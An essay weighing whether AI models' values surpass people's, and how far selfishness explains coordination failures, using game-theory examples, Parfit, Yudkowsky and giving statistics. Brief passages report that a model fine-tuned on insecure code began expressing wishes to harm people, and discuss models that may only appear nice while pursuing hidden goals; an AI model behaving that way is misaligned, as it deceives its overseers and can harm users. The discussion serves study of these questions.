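# Are AI models' values better than people's, and does human selfishness explain coordination failures?

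## What is being compared and by what standard

A coordination failure occurs when a group ends up with a result that nearly all its members would trade for another achievable one, but no member can make the change alone. Overfishing is a standard example. Economists usually explain such failures by incentives. Each person chooses the best option available, given what the others do. Some writers on artificial intelligence put more of the blame on what people want. They say that people mostly want good things for themselves, and that what works as an incentive depends on what people want. They add that large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often come across as kinder and fairer than the average person, which could matter a good deal if these programs take over decisions that people make now.

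Written out, the argument has five steps:

1. People are mostly selfish. They give much more weight to their own interests than to those of strangers.
2. They would stay that way on reflection, meaning after they had thought longer, and with better information, about what they value.
3. Their selfishness explains many coordination failures.
4. Today's frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models available) care more for others than a typical person does.
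5. The values of such models could therefore improve the long-run future.

"Selfish" here means giving a stranger's gain less weight than one's own, and does not imply cruelty. It can be measured by the care weight, the number *a* by which a person multiplies a stranger's gain when adding it to their own. A person with a care weight of 0 is wholly selfish, and one with a care weight of 1 is impartial. Someone with a care weight of 0.1 would give up £1 only if a stranger gained more than £10 by it. Extra concern for family, friends or one's own group is called partiality and is separate from the care weight, so a man who would die for his daughter may still have a care weight close to 0.

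Each step of the argument could be false even if the others are true. People may be less selfish than the argument needs. *Altruism Versus Egoism Across the World* (2026), which draws on more than 900,000 participants from over 100 countries, found that people endorse altruistic motives more strongly than egoistic ones, though people can endorse a motive without acting on it. Selfish people might become generous if they thought harder. Or they might stay selfish, but their selfishness might explain few coordination failures, since generous people can also fail to coordinate when they lack information or trust. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Inadequate Equilibria*, analyses such failures through incentives and the stable patterns they produce. Models might give kind answers but not act kindly. And a kind model improves the far future only if its successors keep the trait and somebody lets them act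 on it. The claim that models care more than people do does not depend on the first three steps, and could be true even if people were rather generous.

### Four terms from game theory

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. The result need not be good. The AI Safety Book's *Collective Action Problems* notes that agents acting rationally and in their own interest can together produce outcomes that none of them wants. Yudkowsky uses the term "inadequate equilibrium" for a stable state of affairs that is plainly worse than one people could reach together.

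In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other must accept the division. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* illustrates this with Zoë, who has £200 and may share it with Yvonne. If Zoë is wholly selfish, she keeps all of it.

In a public goods game, each player keeps money or pays it into a pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares equally among the players. With four players and a doubled pot, each £1 paid in becomes £2, but the payer gets only 50p of it back, so four selfish players pay in nothing and their money is never doubled.

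A stag hunt is a game in which cooperating is best if the others cooperate and worst if they do not. It has two equilibria, one where everybody cooperates and one where nobody does, and perfectly selfish players can reach either. A group may be stuck in the bad one because its members don't trust each other to cooperate, even if they are no more selfish than the members of a group that does.

### What "better values" could mean

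Someone who calls a model's values better than a person's may mean that the model has wider and more equal concern for others, giving strangers more weight than a person does. They may mean that the model lives up to standards people profess, such as honesty and keeping promises. Or they may mean that many agents with such values would produce better results together.

A hypothetical fishery shows how these meanings differ. A fisher who takes too much gains 10, and the neighbours lose 30 between them. The warden has promised to revoke the licence of anyone who overfishes. The offender loses 40, and the warden earns a bonus of 2 for each licence revoked. A warden with a care weight of 0 will keep this promise to get the bonus. The fishers know this, so nobody overfishes.

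Now suppose everyone in the village, including the warden, has a care weight of 0.2. Once the fish are gone, taking the offender's licence would bring the warden 2, but the warden weighs the offender's loss at 0.2 × 40 = 8 and so doesn't take it. The fishers expect this, and they overfish because they gain 10 and weigh their neighbours' loss at only 0.2 × 30 = 6, so the kinder village loses its fish. Its warden does better than the selfish one on concern, but breaks a promise and helps bring about a worse result.

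The mechanism comes from Povey's Oxford thesis, *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism* (2011), whose central argument is that altruism weakens punishment and with it the incentive to cooperate. In the fishery, this does damage only at care weights between 0.05 and one third. Below that range the warden punishes, and above it no fisher wants to overfish. A warden who thought about next season might also punish out of kindness. Still, the claim that more concern brings better results needs to be checked for each game. If the Chinese economist Mao Yushi is right, even completely benevolent people would have something to argue about. The Adam Smith Institute's *In a society of saints* discusses his paradox, in which customers fight with shopkeepers to pay higher prices.

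### What each standard assumes about ethics

Ranking values by how wide and equal their concern is assumes that impartiality is an ideal, or at least worth moving toward. Many people deny this. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, defends Eigenism, the view that each person's care for another should depend on how closely connected the two are. By that standard, a model with a care weight of 1 has worse values than an ordinary devoted mother. The larger danger, according to the commentary, is that if impartial concern covers AI systems that might feel more pleasure than humans can, it would imply that we should give them everything.

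Older doubts about moral sainthood concern people rather than machines. In a passage reproduced in the Rabbi Sacks Legacy's *Salvation of the Soul*, Jonathan Sacks asks what happens to a saint's family when the saint gives all the money away. The philosopher Susan Wolf argued in 1982 that a person whose every action is as morally good as possible would be unappealing because they would lack non-moral virtues. Ryan replies in *Hip to Be Square* that moral saints are more complex than Wolf's definition allows.

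These objections apply most strongly to full impartiality, which the five-step argument doesn't require. Anyone who thinks that strangers currently count for too little can call a care weight of 0.3 better than one of 0.05. Among people who do accept full impartiality, total utilitarians want the greatest sum of wellbeing. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI and economics, argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that for them it hardly matters in itself whether AI systems share human preferences, as long as the systems are beings whose welfare counts and they get what they want. Barnett adds in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that ranking "human values" above "AI values" is largely arbitrary from an impartial view.

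The standard of professed morality needs the least ethical theory. It judges people and models by whether they follow the rules people profess, so both a believer in objective moral truth and a sceptic can use it. Its weakness is that people choose how demanding those rules are. *The Economic Perspective On Moral Standards* (2018) compares society's target for a "good person" to a sales target, which works only if people can reach it. If the standard is low for that reason, a person may meet it while doing very little for strangers, and a model that meets it easily has given only weak evidence of good values.

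Keeping moral standards is also different from doing what a user asks. *Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future* separates three things a developer might fit a model to: users' task preferences, human values, and idealized values. It argues that most work on the leading systems concerns task preferences. A model that faithfully serves a selfish user may be a very good assistant, but it doesn't add to the amount of concern for others in the world.

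Judging by results requires a ranking of outcomes, which is easy in the fishery, where everyone wants the fish to survive, but very hard for the long-run future. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) gives an example from population ethics. On the total view, the welfare value of a population depends only on the sum of its welfare, while on critical-level views an extra happy life adds value only if its welfare is above some threshold. A critical-level theorist's ideal world might have only about 1% of the value attainable on the total view, and the total view's ideal world might be bad on a critical-level view. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that reflective AI systems would find the right answer if there is one. If there is none, the essay proposes that they decide like a parliament, with seats allocated according to the theories people would hold after reflection.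 So the case for the fifth step doesn't depend on philosophers agreeing about whether moral facts exist, though what would count as success depends on whether they do.

### Which people

The natural benchmark for the claim about models is the median person. Tom Davidson uses a similar one in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a Forethought research note, where he argues that future AI systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than "a randomly selected human".

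But the typical person's values may not predict what a group does. Suppose a village has a hundred people, and a well would cost its builder fifty times what any one villager gains from it. If everybody has a care weight of 0.1, nobody builds the well, because the builder's own gain plus a tenth of everyone else's comes to about eleven. If ninety villagers have a care weight of 0 and ten have a care weight of 1, the average is the same and the median is lower, yet any of the ten would build it. Where a single poacher can ruin things for everyone, the outcome depends instead on the people who care least. People do differ widely. Nautilus' *People Really Want to Be Good* reports that organ donors and effective altruists (members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others) scored much higher on altruistic motivation than the people the researchers compared them with.

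A third comparison is between models and the people who hold power, who are not a random sample of the population. This comparison may matter most for the long-run future. It could favour models more or less than a comparison with the median person does, depending on what sort of person and what sort of AI system end up in charge.

AI models' values also vary. Anthropic found that its Claude Sonnet 4.6 model leans towards warmth and deference to the user, while Claude Opus 4.7 leans towards accuracy and guarding against misuse. Claude also expresses warmth most in Arabic and Hindi conversations, and rigour most in English and Russian ones.

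### How a model comes to have anything like values

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that good prediction requires the model to represent characters. In one of their examples, a model with only this training completes a story about Linda, who wants a reference from her former colleague David. David wants the same job and writes a lukewarm one. To continue such a story, a model needs some representation of David's ambition, and it could presumably produce a generous David as well. In post-training, developers adjust the model to make helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies more likely, which refines one character, the Assistant. On this account, asking about a model's values mostly means asking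 about the Assistant's.

Some odd experimental results fit the account. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people. When they changed the requests so that the user openly asked for insecure code, the wider effect disappeared. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by what the code implies about its author, since inserting a security hole is a sign of bad character only when nobody asked for it. If they are right, a little training in decency might affect a model's behavior widely, and so might a small mistake in training.

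*Value Drifts* (2025) found that the supervised fine-tuning stage of post-training, in which developers train a model on sample answers, set the model's values. Preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better, changed those values very little with the usual data, because the two answers in a pair expressed nearly the same values. With artificial pairs that differed sharply in values, preference optimization could override the earlier values. Whoever picks the sample answers and the pairs therefore strongly influences how caring a model seems.

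It is disputed whether AI models have better values than people or only seem to. Forethought contrasts evolution, which often rewarded people for selfishness, with training, which rewards models for appearing nice and helpful. A model might learn to appear nice without being nice. On one view, the underlying model has its own goals and plays the Assistant to serve them, like a monster in a friendly mask. On another, the model is closer to a simulation engine with no goals of its own, and the Assistant is a person inside the simulation. Marks and colleagues describe both views and are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* is more doubtful, calling persona theory an incomplete model of how AI behaves now and will behave later.

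The distinction between a value and a trained way of behaving may matter less for results than it seems. A trained way of behaving that governed everything a model did, whether or not anyone was watching, would have the same effects as a value. Researchers can test whether a model's choices are consistent with one another.

The findings on that are mixed. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, answered the same questions five times. They were consistent on mathematics but gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions on a subjective task, predicting which emoji goes with a tweet. However, a person could give inconsistent answers on that task and still have firm morals.

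Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a more telling test. Mazeika and colleagues had reported in 2025 that models show coherent preferences when forced to choose between pairs of statements, and that larger models are more coherent. Ajayi and colleagues took 100 of those statements and wrote six variants of each, three that weakened whatever made the statement attractive or unattractive and three that strengthened it. They had models choose between each of the seven versions and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, so it should never choose a statement less often as the statement gets better.

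OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed in 41.3% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better in both conditions, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so a larger model is not necessarily more coherent.

The test is strict, since a single small dip counts as a failure and seven different rates in random order would pass only about once in 5,040 tries. But a model that always picked the alternative would pass every time. The scores look like those of a system with real but patchy preferences. Bentham's Bulldog, who thinks AI systems are already nicer than people, still would not hand them important decisions until their preferences are more consistent and stable.

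## Which coordination failures selfishness explains, in theory

Selfishness explains a coordination failure if the failure would go away once the people involved cared more about each other. In simple games, we can work out how much more they would need to care. A tiny amount is enough in some games, but in others the failure would remain however much they cared.

### When a player pays into the pot

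Take a public goods game with *n* players and a multiplier of *r*. A player who pays in £1 gets back £*r*/*n*, and so does each of the other *n* − 1 players. Someone with a care weight of *a* counts each of those other gains at *a* times its size, and so pays in when

(*r*/*n*)(1 + *a*(*n* − 1)) > 1,

which is the same as

*a* > (*n* − *r*) / (*r*(*n* − 1)).

Suppose four players can each pay into a pot that is doubled and shared equally. For each pound a player pays in, they lose 50p and the other three gain 50p each. A player will therefore pay in everything if they value the others' gains more than one third as much as their own, and nothing if they value them less. This holds whatever the others do, so the choice doesn't depend on trust.

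In a very large group the threshold is about 1/*r*. If each £1 does £100 of good in total, a care weight just over 0.01 is enough for someone to contribute. So selfishness can explain a country's failure to pay for something that valuable only if most people's care weights are close to 0. Otherwise, people may not know how much good their money would do. Someone with a care weight of 0.05 who thinks that £1 does only £10 of good will keep it, but would give it if they knew the true figure.

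*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) defines a game's selfishness level as the smallest fraction α of the whole group's payoff that must be added to each player's own payoff to make the best outcome for the group a Nash equilibrium. The equivalent care weight is *a* = α/(1 + α). For the public goods game, Apt and Schäfer derive α = (1 − *r*/*n*)/(*r* − 1). With four players and a doubled pot, α is 0.5, so the care weight is 0.5/1.5, which is again one third. The formula implies that the temptation to keep one's money grows with the number of players and shrinks as the multiplier rises. Apt and Schäfer note that experimental economists have observed both effects.

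The effect of group size depends on whether the benefit is divided among the members, though. Big groups are harder to organise when they have to split a pot of money, but when everyone gets the whole benefit, as with clean air, a big group needs less kindness from each person. Suppose each £1 spent on clean air is worth 50p to every resident, however many there are. With *n* residents, the threshold is 1/(*n* − 1), which is one third for four residents and 0.01 for 101. Apt and Schäfer find the same pattern in a prisoner's dilemma with many players, where each can pay a cost to give every other player a fixed benefit.

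In other games the threshold depends on how tempting it is to cheat. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, each player gets that amount. If they differ, both get the lower number, but the player who named it also gains a bonus and the other loses the same amount. Selfish players who think it through undercut each other down to 2. If both start at 100, a player who switches to 99 gains the bonus minus 1, and the other loses the bonus plus 1. A care weight of one third stops the undercutting when the bonus is 2, but it takes 0.96 when the bonus is 50.

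In an overused commons, by contrast, the outcome improves gradually as people care more about each other. In Apt and Schäfer's version, each player chooses how much of a shared resource to take, and every unit becomes less valuable as the total taken rises. They find that the selfishness level is infinite, so only a care weight of 1 gets the group to the exact optimum. Near the optimum, taking slightly more barely lowers the group's total and still benefits the taker, so anyone who isn't fully impartial takes slightly more. The resulting losses may be small, though. Selfishness explains most of the waste in this game, and moderate care would remove most of it. With ten users, the equilibrium gives the group 33% of the best possible total at a care weight of 0, 54% at 0.1 and 92% at 0.5.

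### Taxes, promises and other substitutes for care

Selfish people can also escape some of these traps without becoming any kinder. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, collects many examples of the trap: commuters who would all travel faster if they all took the bus, soldiers who are each safer running away but die in greater numbers if everybody runs, fishermen who empty the sea. Some of his solutions are political. A government can make the selfish choice impossible, as an inescapable tax does, or it can attach a penalty to it. Four wholly selfish players would vote for a rule that made everyone pay into the doubled pot, since each would then get £2 for every £1. (A moral public good, meaning something that many people want to exist for moral reasons whoever pays for it, raises the same choice between gifts and taxes.)

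So a country of selfish people with a working government might have good roads and clean rivers. But somebody has to campaign for the rule, and Parfit observes that this campaigning is another public good, because everyone benefits from the new rule whether or not they helped bring it about. He thinks the problem may be small in a well-organised democracy, where it may be enough for people to understand the dilemma and vote. Elsewhere, people may never reach a political solution unless some of them are willing to do their share even though it is worse for them, but once the solution exists it may last without such people.

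Parfit's moral solutions change people without changing their situation. People might become trustworthy, so that each can promise to cooperate if everyone else promises too. They might become reluctant to free-ride, follow Kant's test and do only what they could rationally will everyone to do, or have what Parfit calls sufficient altruism. Only sufficient altruism depends on the care weight. Someone who cares little for strangers but always keeps his word can be a good partner in a joint agreement, at least in a group small enough for everyone to sign up. Low care weights therefore produce a failure only when the institutions and habits of honesty that would have made up for them are also missing.

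Parfit points out that pure altruists, who give their own interests no weight, can also face the same dilemma in reverse. Suppose two people each own a coat that is worth 10 to its owner but only 5 to the other person, because it fits them badly. Two pure altruists would swap coats and both be colder. Impartial people, with a care weight of 1, would keep their own coats because they count their own interests as much as the other person's.

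### Two altruists hunting hare

Suppose two hunters must each choose between stag and hare without knowing what the other will do. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0. Both are perfect altruists with a care weight of 1, so each wants the highest joint total.

Two hunters who want the highest joint total will both hunt hare if each expects the other to. If one switched to stag, that hunter would get nothing and the other would still get 3, so the total would fall from 6 to 3. Their expectations are correct and neither has a reason to switch, though both would prefer the total of 8 from hunting stag together. Selfish hunters with the same expectations would also hunt hare. The weight a hunter gives the other's payoff doesn't affect the choice, because hunting stag alone loses the hunter 3 and leaves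 the other's payoff unchanged.

Care does make a difference when the hunters are unsure of each other. If a hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *p*, stag is the better choice when *p* is greater than 3/(4(1 + *a*)). A selfish hunter has to be more than 75% confident, while a perfect altruist has to be more than 37.5% confident, partly because the altruist doesn't want to leave a partner alone with the stag. Two altruists who each think the odds are even will therefore hunt stag, while two selfish hunters will hunt hare. Altruism narrows the range of expectations that can keep a group in the bad equilibrium, so a small reason for hope should more easily move altruists to hunt stag. But they will still hunt hare if each is confident that the other will.

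Apt and Schäfer's measure gives this game a selfishness level of 0 because the best outcome is already an equilibrium. This means that selfishness does not prevent the best outcome from lasting once the players reach it, but the measure does not show whether they will reach it.

Parfit discusses a case of the same type in which two people's only aim is to make the outcome as good as possible. Each may be doing the best thing available given what the other does, yet together they may produce only the third-best result. He counts this as an objection to their moral theory, but a lesser one than if the theory were self-defeating, and he thinks it can be partly answered. They would have followed the theory equally well if they had reached one of the best results, so the theory allows that result but doesn't ensure it. A prisoner's dilemma is worse because two people who successfully pursue their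 self-interest are guaranteed the poorer result.

Many real public goods combine features of the public goods game and the stag hunt. Parfit notes that a benefit often appears only once enough people contribute. For example, a sea wall that covers only half the beach keeps nobody dry. An altruist has a very good reason to help build the wall if she thinks the village might finish it, but no reason if she is sure it never will.

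### Yudkowsky's three causes

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of inadequate equilibria into three groups. In the first, decision-makers would gain little, or would lose, by doing what helps others. In the second, decision-makers can't reliably learn what someone else knows. In the third, a system is broken in several places at once, so nobody can fix it alone even though a better stable arrangement exists. He admits to stretching the categories to fit everything in, and a single failure often has all three causes.

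Yudkowsky's main example concerns babies who can't digest food and need feeding through a vein. For decades American hospitals used a formula whose fat came entirely from soybean oil, and babies on it suffered liver and brain damage, and some died. He quotes a trial from a popular book on diet in which 18 of 49 babies on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of 42 who received fish oil after their livers were damaged. The numbers are small, but the difference is large. According to Yudkowsky, as late as 2012 only one hospital in the United States could provide the fish-oil formula, and selling it across state lines was illegal. By 2016 a doctor could apply for an emergency permit, but only once the baby had liver damage.

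Yudkowsky tells the story as a conversation in which Simplicio, a student, thinks that other people simply don't care enough about dead babies. Cecie, an economist, answers that this hypothesis isn't needed. She may be right, but the hypothesis could still be partly true. We can check this by going through the people involved and supposing that each of them cared much more.

A doctor who gave a baby an unapproved formula would lose their job. A very caring doctor might accept that to help one baby, but could do it only once, and a more obedient doctor would treat the next baby. A hospital that kept the caring doctor would risk a lawsuit. The parents who might sue already love their baby, and loving the baby more would not help them know which formula was safer.

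Researchers could have settled the question with a large study. But journals reward discoveries more than confirmations, and a scientist who spent years seeking funding for a large confirming study would probably not get it and might not get tenure either. Rough arithmetic shows how concern for others affects this choice. About a thousand American babies a year are born with the bowel condition in question, and roughly two thirds of them develop liver disease from the feeding. Based on the trial's figures, the better formula would spare about 180 of them a year from death or a transplant. Suppose that sparing one baby is worth as much as ten research careers. A researcher who could bring about the change alone by giving up one career would do so at a care weight of only 0.0006, counting just the first year's babies. But if other obstacles reduce the chance that the sacrifice works to one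 in a thousand, the required weight rises to 0.56. With that many obstacles, fairly decent people can make the same choice as people who hardly care about others.

The journals' situation is closer to a stag hunt. University hiring committees look for papers in prestigious journals because good researchers publish there, and good researchers publish there because hiring committees look. An editor who insisted on confirmed results would lose the most exciting papers to a rival. The editor might gladly accept that for the babies' sake, but the journal would lose its influence and the field would carry on as before. It would help if editors, committees and researchers changed together, but even very kind people can't do that without some way of agreeing when to change.

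Concern might have done more among officials. At one point the only approved American supplier of fat for these feeds left the market, and patients went without any fat, which can kill adults. Regulators took about two years to allow imports from Europe. They had the power to act, but the delay harmed other people, which is what Yudkowsky means by deciders who are not beneficiaries. This first cause is selfishness almost by definition, because a decider who gave full weight to the patients' interests would share in every benefit to them. "People respond to incentives" and "people are selfish" are therefore not always rival explanations, since the threat of losing tenure deters only someone who minds losing it more than they mind what happens to the babies.

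Most of the public had never heard of the problem. Someone who knew about it could have raised the alarm, but many people are warning about many things. Cecie compares this to the market for used cars, where buyers can't tell whether a seller is honest, so they offer less, and honest sellers with good cars gradually leave. If everyone cared about strangers as much as about themselves, and everyone knew this, sellers would have no reason to lie and buyers could believe them. Universal kindness would therefore remove some of the problem of unequal information, but people would still make sincere mistakes. A listener faced with five hundred kind people, each convinced that a different cause is the urgent one, would still need a way to find out who is right.

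Selfishness therefore explains more of this case than Cecie allows, but less than Simplicio supposes. Caring more about others would have pushed officials, and perhaps some researchers, to act. It would have changed little at the journals, and it would have helped the public only if they could also find out whom to believe.

### When loving parents lose their children

Completely unselfish people can still fall into a prisoner's dilemma if they care especially about different people. In Parfit's example, two parents who are strangers and can't communicate each have four children, all in mortal danger. Each parent can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. If both save their own, two children live, but if both save the other's, six live, three from each family. Yet whatever the other parent does, each parent ends up with one more living child by saving their own.

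In his terms, the ordinary morality under which parents should put their own children first is "directly collectively self-defeating" in this case. If everyone follows it successfully, everyone achieves the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had. Each parent ends up with fewer of their *own* children alive, so even a parent who cares about nothing else has cause to regret the result. The objection therefore does not depend on thinking that all children matter equally. Self-interest is self-defeating in the same way in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

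Rescues like this are rare, but the same conflict is common among larger groups. Poor fishermen who take too many fish to feed their families may leave all their families hungrier. Barnett counts money spent on family and friends as selfish spending, and by that definition these fishermen are selfish. If selfishness means neglecting strangers for one's own sake, they are not, since a fisherman might go without supper so that his children can eat. More concern for other people's children would solve the problem. In the rescue, a parent who valued each stranger's child more than a third as much as their own would save the three.

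Parfit thinks it better on the whole that parents go on loving their children, even if this sometimes makes it impossible for them to save the larger number. But a parent can love a child and still contribute to most public goods, and he argues that each should contribute when enough others will. Enough parents contribute when each contributor's own children do better than if nobody had contributed, and the threshold is the smallest number for which this is true. If the doubled pot belonged to four parents, that number would be three, since three contributors would each get back £1.50 for every £1 they put in. He thinks a moral rule is necessary because a parent who held back while the other three paid would do even better.

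A defender of ordinary morality can answer that it is meant to guide individuals, not groups. Parfit replies that most accounts treat morality as a collective code, an answer to how we should all act. He adds that if parents could talk to each other, ordinary morality itself would require them to promise not to put their own children first, provided that the others promised the same. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, counts this among the most interesting results of Parfit's early work, because critics usually accuse impartial consequentialism of defeating itself, and the argument suggests that ordinary morality is more likely to do so.

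Concern limited to one group can also hurt people outside it, so whether more concern would help depends on who receives it. Apt and Schäfer consider the standard model of rival firms that each choose how much to produce, and count only the firms' profits as the group's welfare. By that measure, the firms compete too hard. If they cared about one another, they would produce less and charge more, which would leave their customers worse off.

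### Errors and sincere disagreement

In the comments on one of Barnett's posts about human selfishness, a reader wrote that moral, philosophical and strategic errors worried them more than selfishness. The reader found the way most people form their moral views frightening and would rather make humanity better at philosophy than less selfish. They considered wars, costly displays of status and dangerous races to be strategic errors, and suspected that Barnett would attribute them to selfishness. Barnett replied that people exaggerate how far moral reasoning has shaped history, and that ordinary economic forces have mattered much more. Another commenter, whose view was closer to the five-step argument, blamed failures of coordination and long-term planning at least partly on people's selfish, short-term and impulsive motives.

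Some of this is a dispute about labels, and the care weight helps resolve it. If two countries are in an arms race and each would most like to be the only one with the new weapon, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each government would hold back if it gave enough weight to the other country's people. With the most common textbook payoffs (2 each if both hold back, 1 each if both arm, and 3 against 0 if only one does), the threshold is a care weight of one half. If each would instead prefer that nobody had the weapon, and builds it only from fear that the other will, they are in a stag hunt, and reliable inspections would help more than caring about the other country's people. An outside observer could not tell the two cases apart by looking at the weapons. Parfit doubted that the race between the United States and the Soviet Union was a true prisoner's dilemma, because each side could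 see much of what the other deployed and respond to it later.

The reader's point about errors is strongest when sincere altruists disagree. Suppose all the members of two movements have a care weight of 1. Each movement believes its own plan for the country would do 100 units of good and the other's 100 units of harm. If both back down, they toss a coin to choose a plan, so each side values that outcome at 0 on average. If only one fights, its plan wins. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning and the fighting does 20 units of harm.

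Given what it believes, each side should fight whatever the other does. Fighting is worth 100 rather than 0 if the other side backs down, and −20 rather than −100 if it doesn't. So both fight, although both would have preferred the coin toss. This is a prisoner's dilemma between people who aren't selfish at all. A selfish citizen would probably stay at home, because they would experience only a tiny share of either plan's effects. Parfit argues that people who share the same moral aims can't end up in a true prisoner's dilemma, but his argument assumes that they agree about which outcomes are better. The two movements want the same thing for everyone but disagree about how to achieve it. An enforceable agreement would help them, and so would some doubt on each side about whether its own plan was the good one.

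The models above support the third step of the argument only for some failures. The support is strongest where one person's sacrifice does a lot of good whatever other people do, as with the pot, and weakest where nobody gains from moving first or where people honestly disagree about what would help. Algebra alone can't establish which of these situations is more common, because that requires finding out what the people involved know, what they expect of each other and what each choice would bring them.

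Theory also can't establish anyone's actual care weight, and watching a failure may reveal very little about it. Two villages that both hunt hare look alike even if the people in one are much less selfish. A public goods game is more useful. If the experimenter raises the multiplier from 2 to 3 in a four-player game, the care weight needed to contribute falls from one third to one ninth. A player who contributes only at the higher multiplier must have a care weight between those two values, provided they understand the game and want nothing from it except money for themselves and the others.

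## How selfish people are in laboratories, surveys and spending

People look almost wholly selfish in their household budgets but fairly generous in laboratory experiments. Both kinds of evidence are valid within limits, but they measure different things, and neither directly measures how much people value others' welfare relative to their own.

### Household budgets

Barnett's case that people are mostly selfish rests on what they buy. In 2019, American households put 3.1% of their spending into voluntary gifts and charity, and most of the rest went on themselves, their families and their friends. (Barnett expects people to spend much greater wealth in the same way.)

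The current figure is a little lower. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026) puts average household spending in 2025 at $81,905, of which $2,237, or 2.7%, went on "cash contributions". But this category is broad. It includes alimony, child support and the care of students living away from home, according to the bureau's *Glossary*, and the question card in its *Section 19* also lists birthday and wedding money. The bureau's *The New Year and household spending* (2026) gives narrower figures for 2024. The average household gave $781 to churches and other religious organisations and $322 to charities and other organisations, which together made up 1.4% of average spending. Some of the church money presumably paid for buildings and clergy that serve the donors themselves.

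Household surveys probably miss a good deal of giving by the rich. Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026), a summary of an annual study of American philanthropy, estimates that individuals gave $394.2 billion in 2025. That is about $2,860 per household, more than twice the survey's figure for 2024. Give.org's *Wise Giving Wednesday* (2026) puts individual giving at 1.7% of disposable income, down from 2.4% in 2000 and 2005, and adds that fewer, wealthier donors now account for more of the total. The typical household therefore gives less than the average suggests. Only about 5% of all American donations, including those from foundations and companies, went to international causes. If individuals divided their gifts in the same way, they gave those causes about 90 cents out of every $1,000 of disposable income.

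Economists often assume that the benefit of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what a person already has, so a dollar does 100 times as much good for someone living on $800 a year as for someone living on $80,000. The richer person should want to send the poorer person a dollar if their care weight is above 0.01 and they trust that the money will arrive. Most people with that much money send very little. They may have care weights below 0.01, but they may also doubt that charities work, never have done the calculation, or think that helping the poor is a job for governments. We can't tell from people's budgets which explanation is right. Budgets also leave out unpaid help and the taxes people vote for, some of which pay for strangers' schooling and medical care.

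Barnett's other example is that most people eat meat, although many privately admit that they dislike causing animals to suffer. Barnett concludes that people usually act on their selfish preferences when these seriously conflict with their altruistic ones. In 2024 the average American household spent $1,414 on meat, poultry, fish and eggs to eat at home, more than four times what it gave to charities and other non-religious organisations.

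This example has one advantage over the budget figures because a person can stop eating meat without waiting for anyone else to. Still, a shopper may doubt that one purchase affects how many chickens a farm raises. Someone can also care very little about chickens and a lot about human strangers, so meat eating is weak evidence about how people treat each other. It is better evidence that people can tolerate a large gap between the concern they profess and what they do.

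### Dividing money with a stranger

The dictator game removes some of these uncertainties, because the dictator knows that the money will arrive and that the recipient can't retaliate. In Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of more than a hundred published experiments, dictators gave away about 28% of the money on average. About 36% gave nothing, 17% gave exactly half and 5% gave everything.

Those gifts are hard to interpret. Each pound given costs the giver a pound, so anyone with a care weight below 1 should keep all the money if each extra pound matters as much as the last. One possible explanation is that each extra pound matters less the more a player already has from the experiment. If the value of the money grows with the logarithm of the amount, a player with care weight *a* gives away a share of *a*/(1 + *a*), and a gift of 28% implies a care weight of 0.39. That is about 40 times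 the figure in the charity example. But the calculation treats the experiment's money as all that either player owns, and £10 hardly changes most people's circumstances.

Players may also share because the situation seems to call for it. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a database of replications, describes Zhang and Ortmann's 2014 recheck of Engel's work, which found his results robust with one important exception. Engel had reported no significant effect from letting dictators take money from the other player as well as give it, but Zhang and Ortmann found that dictators give substantially less when they can also take. A player who prefers giving £2 to giving nothing should still prefer it when taking £1 becomes possible, so some of the generosity in the ordinary game is probably a response to the options on offer.

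People differ widely in how much they give in these games. *Are Women More Generous Than Men?* (Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson, 2020) collected raw data on 15,016 people from 53 studies and found that women gave 4 percentage points more than men on average. The paper reports this gap as 0.16 standard deviations, which implies that one standard deviation is about 25 percentage points. A person's sex is therefore a very weak predictor of how much they will give.

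*Social preferences across different populations* describes an apparent conflict in the evidence on how giving differs between societies. Earlier work found that people gave more in societies with more market trade, but Engel found that they gave more in less developed countries, which usually have less market trade.

### Paying in if others do

In repeated public goods games, players typically contribute about half their money at first and less as the game goes on. A fixed care weight can't easily explain this, since it would lead a player to contribute either everything or nothing in every round.

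Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured how each player's contribution depended on what the others gave. Four players each had 20 tokens, and every token in the pot paid 0.4 to each of them. Each player made an ordinary choice and also filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three. The table could determine their earnings, so they had a reason to fill it in honestly. About a third of the players were free riders, who put zero in every row. Half were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when the others did.

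With these payoffs, the care weight needed to contribute is one half. A free rider may therefore still care about strangers 0.4 times as much as about themselves, which would be a lot compared with what household budgets show. A conditional cooperator has no fixed care weight. They will give up money for the group but don't want to be the only one doing so, which makes the game much more like a stag hunt. Four people who exactly match each other's contributions can keep contributing everything or nothing, depending on what they expect the others to do.

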